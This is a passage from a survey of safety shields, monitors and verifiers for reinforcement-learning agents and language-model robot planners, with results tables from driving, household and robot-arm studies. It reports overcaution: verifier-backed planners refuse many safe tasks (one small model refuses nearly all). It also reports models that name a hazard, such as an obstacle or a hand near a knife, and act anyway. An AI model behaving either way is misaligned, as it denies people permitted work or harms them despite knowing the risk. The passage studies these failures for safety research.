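PACT's trigger measures only the disagreement between dropout runs. The 0.37 in the earlier example would exceed its threshold of 0.1, but a 50–50 split that stayed the same in every run would not.

| | 6 by 6 | 6 by 6, slippery | 8 by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner alone | 93% | 64% | 79% |
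| Language model alone | 47% | 47% | 42% |
| ASK with the same language model | 89% | 63% | 74% |
| PACT | 98% | 93% | 100% |
| Share of PACT's moves from the language model | 28% | 58% | 81% |

The first four rows give goal-reaching rates. The last row understates the computation required, because the language model builds its plan one move at a time. A 15-move plan needs at least 15 calls, plus any corrections.

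Even on the slippery maps, PACT checks plans as if every move will work as intended, so a plan can pass even if it runs beside a hole that the robot might slip into. PACT made 2.85 new plans per episode on these maps, compared with 1.06 on the 8-by-8 maps, and still failed 7% of the time.

The paper attributes PACT's lead mainly to commitment, which means keeping to an accepted plan. It cites SayCan, an earlier method that relied on the language model about as often as PACT on the slippery maps but succeeded in only 53% of episodes. SayCan chooses one step at a time, but it also lacks PACT's simulated check, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of commitment from that of checking.

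PACT is also not compared with an ordinary search program, which could easily find a safe route through 64 cells given the same map and hand-written program. A language model would be more useful where nobody can write such a program, but PACT's check also requires one. A learned world model could replace the hand-written program, but its errors would then carry over into the check.

With a reliable check, a bad plan causes a delay instead of harm. Suppose 30% of a language model's plans are unsafe and it gets three independent attempts. Without a check, the robot would carry out an unsafe plan 30% of the time. A perfect check would reject every unsafe plan, but all three attempts would fail in 0.3³, or 2.7%, of cases. A better language model would make such failures rarer, but it couldn't make up for hazards that the check misses.

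The robot also needs something safe to do when no plan passes. Banerjee and colleagues' system then follows a proven backup policy, but PACT returns control to the learner, whose uncertainty may have been the reason for waiting.

### The cost of asking

Calls to a language model take time and often money. In 2024, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Intelligent Interactions between an Agent and an LLM*, trained a policy to decide when to ask. Their language models, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, chose subtasks such as "go to the red door", and ready-made controllers carried them out. The asking policy, called When2Ask, learned to maximise

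Σ [γᵗrₜ − λ · 1(the agent asks and the plan stays the same)]

where 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A question therefore costs λ only if the answer changes nothing. The table gives calls per episode and success rates in three door-and-key tasks:

| When the agent asks | One key | Several coloured keys | Moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| After finishing a subtask or reaching a time limit | 1.6 calls, 59% | 2.0 calls, 43% | 2.3 calls, 43% |
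| At every step | 25.8 calls, 100% | 62.0 calls, 49% | 39.5 calls, 94% |
| At random, half the time | 12.8 calls, 100% | 23.8 calls, 81% | 20.7 calls, 93% |
| When the learned policy decides | 4.2 calls, 100% | 3.3 calls, 83% | 6.9 calls, 92% |

The learned policy made at most about a sixth as many calls to the language model as asking at every step, and did about as well or better. With coloured keys, asking at every step was much worse than asking half the time, probably because the extra questions gave the language model more chances to replace a good plan with a bad one.

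Hu and colleagues tested their method in a simulated home, where a robot had to fetch and place an object. They report success in 35.6% of trials, with an average of eight calls to the language model. Asking at random took 296 calls and succeeded in 1.2% of trials. The fixed rule succeeded in only 2.0%, partly because the robot often finished walking where it couldn't see the object.

When2Ask penalizes the agent for asking a question if the answer confirms its current plan. This penalty would suit a safety check poorly, because the agent may be right to check before a risky step even if the plan doesn't change.

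Another way to reduce calls to the model is to make them only during training. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning with Selective Vision-Language Model Supervision* (Merler, Bonetta and Magnini, 2025) uses a model with 4 billion parameters that takes an image of the Frozen Lake map as input. The model suggests a move when the learner's action probabilities are too evenly spread and a random draw also allows it. The system stores each suggestion and reuses it when the learner returns to the same state.

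The vision-language model failed completely when it acted alone, but it made training more reliable. With its help, PPO learned the task in all five runs, whereas some runs without it stayed at a return near zero. Training took about 90 minutes with the model and 85 without it. The learner can recover from bad suggestions because training lowers the probability of moves that lead to poor results.

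New calls stopped after about 18,000 of the 500,000 training steps, when the store held about 120 answers. Merler and colleagues take this as a sign that the learner had become confident, but it could still have been using stored answers rather than acting alone. The researchers did not count falls into holes during training, and a fall carried no penalty.

### When the language model controls the robot

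In the second arrangement, the language model makes the decisions that need checking. In *SAFEHARNESS*, Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that control a robot arm by writing programs. Each task had a goal, such as putting orange juice in a basket, and an obstacle that the arm must not touch. The prompt stated this constraint, and the agents often mentioned the obstacle in their reasoning. One agent acknowledged a wine bottle and then moved the arm straight through it.

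Xu and colleagues ran 32 simulated tasks ten times each with two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They counted a collision if the obstacle moved more than 1 mm. "Skills" are stored solutions from earlier tasks together with a ready-made movement policy. The "harness" adds tools and checks for avoiding obstacles.

| Agent | Task completed | No collision | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 31.3% | 50.0% | 22.2% |
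| GPT-5.5 with skills | 56.2% | 43.8% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.5 with skills and harness | 78.8% | 86.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 34.4% | 62.5% | 30.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra with skills | 50.0% | 34.4% | 18.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra with skills and harness | 81.2% | 91.9% | 78.1% |

Without the harness, skills helped the agents complete tasks but made them collide more often. With GPT-6 Astra and skills, more than 60% of the completed tasks involved a collision. The stored solutions came from scenes without obstacles, and the agents tended to repeat them unchanged. The effect was strongest when the obstacle stood next to the target. In those scenes, skills cut GPT-5.5's share of collision-free episodes from 43.1% to 18.1%.

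Xu and colleagues also suggest that the constraint loses influence as the conversation grows, because it appears near the start and tens of thousands of words or word fragments may follow. Their experiments do not isolate this cause.

The harness requires the agent to draw a route before the arm moves. A program outside the language model rejects the route if the gripper, or an object it holds, would pass within 12 cm of the obstacle or less than 5 cm above it, and the agent then draws another. If the arm gets stuck, it stops and the agent plans again from there. For the final grasp or release, a separate rule chooses an approach that keeps clear of a nearby obstacle.

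Route planning and the grasping rule both helped. With GPT-6 Astra, the agent succeeded without a collision in 64.4% of episodes when it had only route planning, 39.4% when it had only the grasping rule and 78.1% when it had both. But the harness also locates the obstacle for the agent, and Xu and colleagues did not test giving the agent that information without also checking its routes. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain came from rejecting bad routes.

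Replanning matters, as results from AEGIS show. This earlier safety filter, which corrects individual movements of a trained policy, raised the share of collision-free episodes from 17.1% to 68.9% and average task completion from 57.8% to 67.5%, but completion on the longest tasks fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Xu and colleagues explain that the filter can block a dangerous movement but cannot choose another route, the same weakness that kept simple backup policies from reaching their goals.

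On a real arm, GPT-5.5 with the harness completed 65% of 40 trials and avoided collisions in 82.5%, compared with 27.5% and 45% without it. The remaining collisions are consistent with the limits of the check, which compares the route with an approximate box around the obstacle and doesn't cover every physical effect during the movement.

### Checking household plans with logic

*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) checks a language model's plans for a household robot against written safety rules. The system, VIRF, can catch a danger that appears only after several harmless steps. Suppose the model plans to put a pot of soup in a microwave and turn the microwave on. The verifier simulates the plan and checks the situation after each step. It has rules that pots are metal and that a running microwave must not contain metal, so it rejects the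 last step.

VIRF then sends the language model a report that lists the step, the broken rule and the facts behind it. In this example, the new plan is to pour the soup into a glass bowl first. If a fact is missing, such as what a container is made of, VIRF asks the user. If the language model finds no safe plan, it refuses the task.

Wu and colleagues tested VIRF with Google's Gemini 2.5 on 210 simulated kitchen tasks, some of them inherently unsafe:

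| Version | Plans with a hazardous action | Goals completed | Unsafe tasks not refused | Safe tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, one attempt | 11.9% | 56.8% | 32.7% | 16.5% |
| Safety rules added to the prompt | 0.9% | 70.5% | 13.3% | 21.4% |
| Verifier that only rejects plans | 0% | 63.4% | 15.9% | 33.0% |
| VIRF, with explanations | 0% | 77.3% | 12.1% | 20.2% |

Adding the rules to the prompt removed most of the hazardous actions, and the verifier removed the rest. The verifier's explanations raised goal completion by 14 percentage points compared with rejection alone. VIRF still refused a fifth of the safe tasks. It also went ahead with 12.1% of the unsafe ones, although the resulting plans contained no action that the benchmark counts as hazardous.

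A single report from the verifier was nearly enough. When the language model alone had failed a task, Wu and colleagues gave it one report and let it try again without a further check. This version completed 76.8% of goals and also produced no hazardous plans. It had the advantage of receiving reports only for tasks it was known to have failed, but nothing would have stopped a second dangerous plan.

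VIRF produced no hazardous plans in 210 tasks, but the true rate on similar tasks could still be as high as about 1.4%, at 95% confidence. The result also depended on scene descriptions that a person had corrected. VIRF's own vision system identified objects with 76.3% accuracy, and the verifier cannot detect a danger from an object missing from the scene description.

The choice of rules mattered as much as the logic. With only the 92 rules drawn from safety documents, VIRF produced hazardous plans 11.0% of the time, hardly better than the language model alone. With only the hand-written common-sense rules, it did so 1.0% of the time. Many of the benchmark's hazards are simple actions such as throwing or breaking things, while the rules from the documents covered subjects such as food hygiene and chemicals.

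Tests with weaker language models show both limits of the arrangement. With Qwen-72B, VIRF completed only 47.6% of goals, and 1.3% of its plans were hazardous. The robot acts only on plans that pass the verifier, so the verifier must have passed some that the benchmark classes as hazardous. With the much smaller Qwen-7B, no plan was hazardous, but VIRF completed no goals and refused 97.9% of the safe tasks.

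VIRF takes one to two seconds to check one step, although it can check the steps of a plan in parallel. This delay is acceptable for a kitchen robot that can wait or refuse before it starts. A car approaching a lorry would need a backup policy that acts while the language model plans and the verifier checks.

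## When the rules or the model are wrong

A shield's safety proof applies only to its model, so a correct proof doesn't rule out a crash when the model is wrong. The car's model assumes that the brakes slow it by 5 m/s². If they slow it by only 4 m/s² on a wet road, stopping from 10 m/s takes 12.5 m instead of 10 m. A shield that lets the car hold its speed at a gap of 16 m leaves it only 11 m to stop, and the car hits the lorry. A shield can also fail because it receives false information or because its rules are wrong.

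### Turning sensor data into facts

Rules for the small grid refer to facts such as "the pit is to the right", but a camera supplies only pixels. If the software that translates pixels into facts mistakes the pit for floor, the trigger allows a fatal move even though the rule is correct.

Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train this translation alongside the learner. Labelling every fact in every image would be expensive, so their method, NSAM, uses only one label per move: whether it broke a rule. One of their tasks is Sudoku with pictures of handwritten digits, where the agent fills one cell at a time and must not repeat a number in a row or column. Each move works as follows:

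1. A neural network reads the image and sets the probabilities in a logic circuit.
2. The circuit, built from the rules, gives zero probability to impossible descriptions, such as two numbers in one cell. It returns the most likely of the others.
3. A mask removes the actions that this description rules out, and the learner chooses from the rest.
4. The label for the move goes into the network's training data.

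If the circuit gives a move a 90% chance of being legal, the training loss is 0.11 when the move is legal and 2.3 when it breaks a rule. The circuit also applies what it learns from one move to related moves. After training on one illegal move, NSAM made four moves less likely, while PPO with an adjustable penalty made only that move less likely.

The table shows the share of episodes with at least one broken rule at the end of training:

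| Task | PPO | PPO with adjustable penalty | NSAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture Sudoku, 2 by 2 | 60.0% | 25.0% | 6.1% |
| Picture Sudoku, 5 by 5 | 100% | 100% | 2.5% |
| Placing 10 chess queens | 100% | 100% | 1.5% |

NSAM can prevent rule violations only after encountering them, so it broke the rules most often early in training. Such violations are harmless in Sudoku but dangerous for an agent beside a pit. Designers build the circuit only once, but its size can grow exponentially with the number of facts and rules, and 5-by-5 picture Sudoku already needed 125 facts and 782 constraints. The circuit also ensures only that a description is possible, not that it is correct, so a network that mistakes a 1 for a 4 may still produce a legal board.

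*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) avoids the need to translate an environment into a symbolic model. Its MiniGridSafe library contains grid worlds with slippery floors and moving opponents, and it generates the model from the same definition as the world. A companion tool, TempestPy, computes a shield from the model and connects it to standard training software.

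In one world, the agent crosses slippery ground beside lava. With shields that allowed a 1% or 0.1% risk, it earned a high reward early and rarely fell in. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training. In another world, the shield was designed as if a patrolling opponent would always make the move that was worst for the agent. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one kept getting caught.

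The model matches the world here because a program defines both. No program defines a real warehouse, so somebody still has to build the model and the translation. TempestPy also handles every state individually, which limits it to small worlds.

### When the agent cannot tell where it is

Even with accurate sensors, an agent may not know which state it is in. Suppose the robot on the small grid cannot tell whether it is in the start cell or the cell left of the pit. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) track all the states that fit what the agent has done and observed. Their shield allows an action only if it is safe from every one of those states and the agent can stay safe afterwards.

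| Move | Result from the start cell | Result from beside the pit | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Beside the pit | In the pit | Blocks it |
| Left | Start cell | Start cell | Allows it |
| Up | Top row, column 1 | Top row, column 2 | Allows it |

The robot can find out where it is by moving left, but it can also reach the goal without knowing. If it goes up and then right four times, it ends in the top right corner from either cell, and "down" then takes it to the goal.

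The shield needs a list of the possible results of each action but not their probabilities. If the rules only forbid harm, the list may include results that never happen, but it must not omit any that can. If the rules also require the agent to reach a goal, the list must be exact. Otherwise, a route that exists only in the model could make a dead end look acceptable.

Carr and colleagues tested the shield on six grid tasks with a learning algorithm called REINFORCE. An agent could break the safety condition at most once per episode, and training lasted 5,000 episodes. In two versions, they started to remove the shield after 1,000 episodes, either all at once or by applying it less and less often. The figures are averages over the six tasks:

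| Version | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The agent thus depended much less on the shield when it was removed gradually rather than suddenly, though some violations still occurred. The shield also helped the agent learn. In a maze of traps, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without the shield, but reached the exit after about 47 steps with it. Giving the agent the set of possible states instead of a shield helped less and did not keep it safe. Computing the shields took 2 to 167 seconds for models with 37 to about 6,000 states.

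The shield was less useful in a task where the agent had to escape from a faster robot. An agent moving at random reached the exit in about 1% of episodes without the shield and 8% with it, and the shield barely improved the learner. In another task, a rover had to cross a grid without running out of fuel, and the shield sent it back to recharge whenever it might run out. When episodes were very short, an unshielded rover that took the risk often arrived, while the shielded one did not.

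Like other classical shields, this one treats rare events the same as common ones, so a camera error that occurs once in a thousand images can still add a wrong position to the set. Scarbro and Mangal (2026) show in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* that this can make the shield too cautious to use. They instead use labelled data to estimate the rate of each misreading, with a confidence interval.

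The numbers in their worked example also fit the robot. Suppose there is a 40% to 60% chance that it is in the start cell. The detector outputs "start" 70% to 90% of the time in that cell, and 20% to 40% of the time beside the pit. If the output is now "start", the lowest probability that the robot really is there is

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 54%

and the highest is 87%. The shield uses the lower figure, so it would block "right" if the designer required a probability of at least 60%.

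The ranges soon become too complicated to calculate exactly, so Scarbro and Mangal compute wider ranges guaranteed to contain them. This version has a safety proof but was too slow for the largest models they tested. A faster, sampling-based version could handle larger models but has no such proof. The proof requires the true error rates to lie within the intervals, and intervals based on clear days may not contain the error rates in fog.

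*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) describes a related method in which the vision system outputs a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The shield then allows only actions that are safe in every state in the set. The case study is a system that guides aircraft along taxiways. Scarbro and Mangal point out that the chosen probability may no longer hold if a new policy takes the agent to different states from those in the data. This weakness matters for reinforcement learning because a learner's policy changes throughout training.

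### Unknown or random dynamics

The shields of Bastani and of Banerjee and colleagues use an exact model to predict each next state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* replaces it with a model learned from the agent's own experience. This model, a *Gaussian process*, predicts an average outcome and a spread, which is wider where the movements are noisy or the data are sparse. The shield still simulates the backup policy, but a whole region of likely states must pass the recoverability test instead of a single path.

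Suppose the car's predicted final gap to the lorry is 1 m and the accepted risk is 0.01% per step. The shield then requires a margin of 3.7 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 0.2 m, the margin is 0.74 m and the shield allows the action. If it is 0.3 m, the margin is 1.1 m and the car has to brake. More data can reduce the standard deviation and so make the shield less restrictive without any change to the rules.

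The risks add up, so 200 steps at 0.01% each give a total risk of at most 2%. This bound depends on the region containing 99.99% of the outcomes. The published formula is right for one uncertain quantity, but the cart and pole have four, so a region of that size would contain only about 99.2% of the outcomes. The proof therefore does not fully support the stated bounds, although the experiments recorded no violations once the model was accurate.

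The table compares returns after training. The two methods with exact models ran in easier versions of the tasks, without noise or disturbances:

| Task | Learned model, backup policy | Exact model, backup policy | Exact model, planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill climbing | 91.3 | 85.1 | 81.2 |
| Obstacle in the way | 22.9 | −1.8 | 20.2 |
| Several obstacles | 15.5 | −1.1 | 11.3 |
| Cart at a target speed | 30.7 | 43.2 | 65.1 |

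In the two obstacle tasks, the learned model beats the planner by less than the variation between runs. Still, learning the model generally did not reduce reward much, except on the cart, where a learner with only a limit on average violations earned a reward of 152 while keeping 98% of episodes safe.

Early in training, the learned model was inaccurate and the agent broke safety conditions. On a simulated hopping robot, the backup policy was known to be safe in such a small set of states that the shield intervened at every step. The robot earned the full 1,000 points for staying upright, but apparently none for moving forward.

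The full version of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* reports that a check on the cart took 0.7 seconds for a five-step simulation and 6.5 seconds for 100 steps. Checking 5,000 random samples instead took 116 seconds for 100 steps and supported a weaker guarantee. The method requires a lot of computation when more than about 20 quantities describe the state, and handling obstacles that move in unknown ways remains an open problem.

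### Missing rules and rules that are too strict

Even a perfect model does not help if the rules describe the wrong dangers. Suppose the small grid has a second hole, in the cell between the pit and the goal, and the robot begins at the start:

| Rules | What happens |
|---|---|
| Stay out of the pit | The robot can step into the second hole without an intervention |
| Stay out of both holes | The robot can reach the goal along the top row |
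| Also stay out of every cell next to the pit | The robot always has a permitted move but can never reach the goal |
| Also never return to a cell | After "up" and "right", the robot has no permitted move |

In the first row, the trigger never fires for the second hole. If the experimenters count unsafe steps using the same rules, they will also record no violations.

In the last row, each rule sounds sensible on its own, but together they trap the robot. Calculating the shield in advance would reveal the conflict, because the start cell would not be in the winning region. If the agent gets stuck anyway, what happens next depends on the design. TempestPy, for example, falls back on the least risky action. The same rules would do less harm as advice, because the learner could ignore them.

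Some rules conflict only when an assumption fails. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high, to prevent flooding, and must stay off when there is methane, to prevent an explosion. The original rules assume that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the shield has no action that satisfies both rules.

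Their system watches for broken assumptions. When it finds one, it pauses the agent, weakens the assumption to fit what happened, and checks whether the agent can still satisfy the rules. If not, it weakens a rule as well and computes a new shield. In the mine, the new rule requires pumping only when there is no methane. The table shows how often each version complied with the repaired rules, averaged over ten runs for the DQN learners:

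| Version | Complied in training | Complied after the assumption failed | Reward after it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original rules | 100% | 0% | −821 |
| Fixed controller, repaired rules | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |
| DQN, original shield | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| DQN, shield repaired while running | 100% | 100% | −765 |

The repaired shield restored compliance with little loss of reward, and the learner did better than the fixed controller with the same rules. Georgescu and colleagues got similar results in Seaquest, where the submarine's oxygen began to run out twice as fast as the shield assumed. The original shield always failed, while the repaired one always kept the submarine from running out. A shield given the correct oxygen rule from the start was equally safe and led to somewhat higher average reward (76 against 59), though the difference was within the variation between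 runs.

Repairs can be slow when there are many rules, and the water in a mine keeps rising while the agent waits. Weakening a rule also means deciding which danger matters more, and the software does this without human input. The system can detect a broken assumption only if it involves something already in the rules, so carbon monoxide in the mine, which the rules don't include, would trigger neither the shield nor a repair.

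## Unsafe steps and goal reaching in driving and robotics

Simulated traffic and real robots combine hidden hazards, imprecise models and little time to compute. They also show the trade-off between safety and reaching the goal, because a car can avoid every pedestrian by driving very slowly, but it also has to reach its destination.

### A planner that drives and a learner that saves time

In *HyPlan*, the planner chooses the car's actions at every step, and the learner only speeds up the planner's calculations. The system has no trigger or override, so it can't show how well a takeover works, but it does show the benefits and drawbacks of planning all the time.

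1. A neural network predicts where pedestrians and other cars will go.
2. A path planner finds a short route around the predicted positions, which determines the steering.
3. Another planner decides whether to accelerate, hold speed or slow down. It searches through possible futures and allows for what the car cannot see.
4. The learner estimates how well each future will turn out. If it is confident enough, the search stops there.

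The confidence comes from ten dropout runs of the learner's network, corrected with the errors it made on separate scenes.

*Hybrid Deep Reinforcement Learning and Planning for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving* (Gupta and Klusch, 2023) describes HyLEAR, a predecessor that gives the learner a larger role. The planner chooses the speed during training, and the trained learner chooses it afterwards. A path planner still chooses the route, using rules such as "do not drive on the pavement".

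The *HyPlan* tests used about 23,000 scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator. The scenes cover nine types of pedestrian crossing that a German accident study identified as the most critical. In some, a parked car hides the pedestrian.

| System | Who chooses the speed | Crashes | Near misses | Time to goal | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IS-DESPOTp | Planner | 18.4% | 18.9% | 16.9 s | 251 ms |
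| NavA2C | Learner | 13.5% | 24.0% | 13.7 s | 105 ms |
| NavPPO | Learner | 14.6% | 10.2% | 12.7 s | 33 ms |
| HyLEAR | Learner trained by a planner | 13.8% | 14.2% | 15.2 s | 41 ms |
| HyLEAP | Planner helped by a learner | 13.3% | 13.4% | 16.5 s | 226 ms |
| LEADER | Planner helped by a learner | 12.6% | 16.7% | 16.7 s | 267 ms |
| HyPlan | Planner helped by a learner | 12.4% | 8.0% | 20.0 s | 161 ms |

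HyPlan had the lowest rates of crashes and near misses, but it still crashed in one in eight scenes. Its crash rate was 2.3 percentage points lower than NavPPO's but only 0.3 points lower than LEADER's. Without a measure of variation between training runs, the gap with LEADER is not evidence of a difference. HyPlan's lead in near misses is larger.

The results on time are clearer. HyPlan took 57% longer than NavPPO to reach the goal. In the paper's table, its computing time is 1.5 times NavA2C's, 3.9 times HyLEAR's and 4.9 times NavPPO's, a wider range than the "three to four times slower" in the paper's description. At 10 m/s, a car covers 1.6 m during one HyPlan calculation and 0.3 m during one of NavPPO's.

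Stopping the search early saves time but adds some risk. The safest variant of HyPlan never stopped early and was the slowest. A variant that stopped early without correcting the learner's confidence was the fastest and least safe, because that confidence was too high.

The paper also gives each system a safety index, which appears to count the scenarios, out of nine, in which the system failed in fewer than 10% of scenes. HyPlan scored 7 and the others 1 to 4. HyPlan's crash rate averaged 12.4% across all nine scenarios. If it was below 10% in seven of them, it must have averaged over 20% in the other two, so the overall average understates the risk in those two scenarios.

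An index can also change the ranking. In Gupta and Klusch's own tests, HyLEAR beat HyLEAP by 5 to 4 on a similar index, although it had slightly more crashes (19.9% against 19.3%) and near misses (8.5% against 7.4%). Those tests used an earlier set of scenes. On the later set, HyLEAR's crash rate was six percentage points lower, and the near-miss rate for the planner IS-DESPOT was 19% instead of 6%. Neither change shows that a system got better or worse, because the scenes differed.

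### Switching to a slow controller near obstacles

In *Bridging the Gap* (Goldsztejn and Brafman, 2024), a learned policy steers a robot through a simulated hospital with people walking about. When an obstacle comes within a certain radius, a supervisor hands control to a simple controller, which follows a planned path at 0.5 m/s. If the robot gets closer than 30 cm to an obstacle, another rule makes it back away.

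Two *fuzzy rules* make the radius large at high speed and small at low speed. They are fuzzy because a speed can count as partly high and partly low, so a medium speed gives a medium radius. An evolutionary search tuned the rules by trying 16 versions in each of 16 rounds, favouring those with few switches and few critical situations (approaches to within 30 cm).

The learner trained with advice from DWA, a standard navigation planner, and lost reward-like credit for departing from DWA's commands. Goldsztejn and Brafman added the supervisor only after training, partly so that the learner could not exploit the fallback. They ran each version for about 40 episodes; the ranges are 95% confidence intervals:

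| Controller | Critical situations | Time steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| DWA alone | 4.8% ± 3.3 | 226 ± 21 |
| Learner without advice | 20.4% ± 10.9 | 296 ± 40 |
| Learner with advice | 11.4% ± 6.2 | 226 ± 27 |
| Learner with advice, plus supervisor | 3.5% ± 0.7 | 222 ± 25 |

The last two rows differ only in the supervisor, which cut critical situations by more than two-thirds without slowing the robot. The full system's advantage over DWA alone is well within the uncertainty. Critical situations still occurred, although the paper says the fallback guarantees safety. A separate penalty for moving within 50 cm of an obstacle stayed about the same with the supervisor. The supervisor therefore prevented many of the closest approaches but did not clearly keep the robot out of tight spaces.

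On a real robot, nine trials with the full system averaged 36 seconds, and nine with DWA averaged 33. People took over with a joystick 0.2 times per trial with the full system and 1.3 times with DWA. They were also dissatisfied less of the time with the full system (4.7% against 13.6%). But the robot oscillated more with the full system because control kept switching. These trials did not include the learner without its supervisor, so they cannot show how much the supervisor contributed.

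### Adjustable shields and reachability checks

A shield with fixed settings can be too cautious in some places and barely cautious enough in others. In *A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Dawood, Shokry and Bennewitz (2025) let the learner adjust the settings of the controller that serves as its shield. In simulated navigation, their robot reached more goals than robots with classic shields and collided less than robots that had to learn their safety limits during training.

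Dawood and colleagues score each method by the number of goals reached per collision, much as *Recovery RL* uses successes per violation. This ratio combines safety and progress but can hide differences in both. A robot with 90 goals and 3 collisions scores 30, the same as one with 30 goals and 1 collision. The ratio is undefined for a robot that reaches one goal and then parks without ever colliding. Both counts should therefore be reported with the ratio.

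In *Real-Time Reachability for Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Autonomous Navigation*, Potteiger, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2025) combine a symbolic planner that sets waypoints for a quadcopter with a learned policy that flies between them. A *reachability* check calculates which states the quadcopter could reach. The system uses the result to guard the policy's actions and to choose intermediate goals, so it can avoid sending the quadcopter towards places where the guard would have to step in.

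In an environment new to the learner, the quadcopter navigated at least 1.7 times faster than with a leading alternative, while staying safe. The calculations ran in real time on a small onboard computer.

### Successes, violations and safe stops

A robot that fails to reach its goal may have crashed, or it may have stopped because it found no safe way forward. *CSymPlan* (Narendra, Saini and colleagues, 2026) reports these outcomes separately for a robot arm. The system uses no learning. It divides the possible positions and speeds of the arm's hand into cells and works backwards from the goal to find the cells from which the hand can reach it safely. It recalculates when obstacles move. If it finds no safe action, the arm holds its position, tries again or stops.

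The comparison covered 150 simulated trials in shelves, mazes and scenes with a moving obstacle:

| Method | Success | Violation | Safe stop or timeout | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSymPlan | 94% | 0% | 6% | 155 ms |
| Short-term planning by optimisation | 91% | 3.3% | 5.7% | 38 ms |
| Short-term planning by random sampling | 88% | 5.3% | 6.7% | 22 ms |
| Path planner with a separate tracking controller | 74% | 9.3% | 16.7% | 210 ms |
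| Smallest-change safety filter | 83% | 1.3% | 15.7% | 3.1 ms |
| Learned neural controller | 86% | 6.0% | 8.0% | 1.4 ms |

The learned controller succeeded more often than the smallest-change filter, but it had nine violations in 150 trials, while the filter had about two. The filter mostly failed by getting stuck or running out of time, much as in the hallway test.

Narendra and colleagues count both successes and safe stops in a "safe resolution" rate, which was 100% for CSymPlan. A robot that never moved would also score 100%. Learners can also stay safe without completing the task, as some penalty-trained ones did by staying away from their goals.

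On a real arm, 27 of 30 trials succeeded and the other three ended in a safe stop. With no violations in 30 trials, the true violation rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. For the 150 simulated trials, the upper limit is 2%. The formal guarantee covers the hand but not the rest of the arm, and it no longer holds if an obstacle gets in the way before the next calculation is ready.

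### When a safety score rises and the work stops

Safety instructions can also produce agents that are safe because they achieve less. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested five multimodal language models from 2024 as planners for a simulated robot arm. One task is to light a candle with flour nearby, and the safe solution is to move the flour first. The safety prompt includes the instruction to move the flour, while the ordinary prompt includes only the instruction to light the candle.

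The table covers four such tasks with 100 episodes each:

| Model and prompt | Safe and finished | Safe but unfinished | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ordinary | 59% | 7% | 34% |
| GPT-4o, safety | 21% | 52% | 27% |
| Qwen 7B, ordinary | 19% | 10% | 71% |
| Qwen 7B, safety | 47% | 14% | 39% |

With GPT-4o, the safety prompt raised the share of safe episodes from 66% to 73%, but the share that were both safe and finished fell by 38 percentage points. The same kind of prompt raised both shares for Qwen 7B. With Qwen 72B, the share that were both safe and finished rose by 3 points.

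Prompts that encouraged dangerous shortcuts raised GPT-4o's share of safe episodes by 18 points but lowered its share of safely finished tasks by 12 points. Judged by the safety score alone, these prompts would seem to have made the robot safer.

A high completion rate can also hide unsafe behavior. In a plant-watering task, the robot has to move a power strip away before watering. When Zhang and colleagues made the watering can easier to grip, GPT-4o mini's completion rate rose from 64% to 100%, but its rate of safe completion fell from 36% to zero. In Xu and colleagues' tests of the newer GPT-6 Astra, stored skills raised both task completion and collisions.

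Some models also recognised a hazard but failed to act on it. When a person's hand was near some fruit, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 72B identified the danger in all 100 episodes, but the robot went ahead with the knife every time without asking for help. These models would have had a perfect score in a study that measured only the accuracy of the trigger.

### Interventions are not violations

A high intervention rate can go with many violations or none, and so can a low one:

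| Interventions | Violations | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Few | None | The learner avoids danger by itself, or the test contained little danger |
| Many | None | The override works, but the learner needs it or the trigger is too cautious |
| Few | Many | The trigger misses dangerous states |
| Many | Many | The trigger fires too late, or the replacement actions are unsafe |

Not every intervention prevents an accident. If the override stops a car from accelerating towards a lorry, that counts as one intervention, but the learned policy might have swerved into an empty lane at the next step. Only a run without the override can show how many accidents would have happened.

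The meaning of "intervention" varies. Goldsztejn and Brafman count only a person taking the joystick, not the supervisor's own switches. The intervention rate also depends on the unit. In the fruit-cutting task, GPT-4o generated 168 help requests across 88 of 100 episodes, so its rate is either 88% of episodes or 1.68 per episode.

Studies differ just as much in what they call unsafe:

| Source | What counts as unsafe | Measure of progress |
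|---|---|---|
| *HyPlan* | A crash or near miss in a scene | Seconds to the goal |
| Goldsztejn and Brafman | Coming within 30 cm of an obstacle | Time steps per episode |
| Narendra and colleagues | A collision, entering the margin around an obstacle, leaving the workspace or breaking a limit on the robot | Reaching the target and staying there |
| Zhang and colleagues | An unsafe state at the end of the episode | Completing the task |

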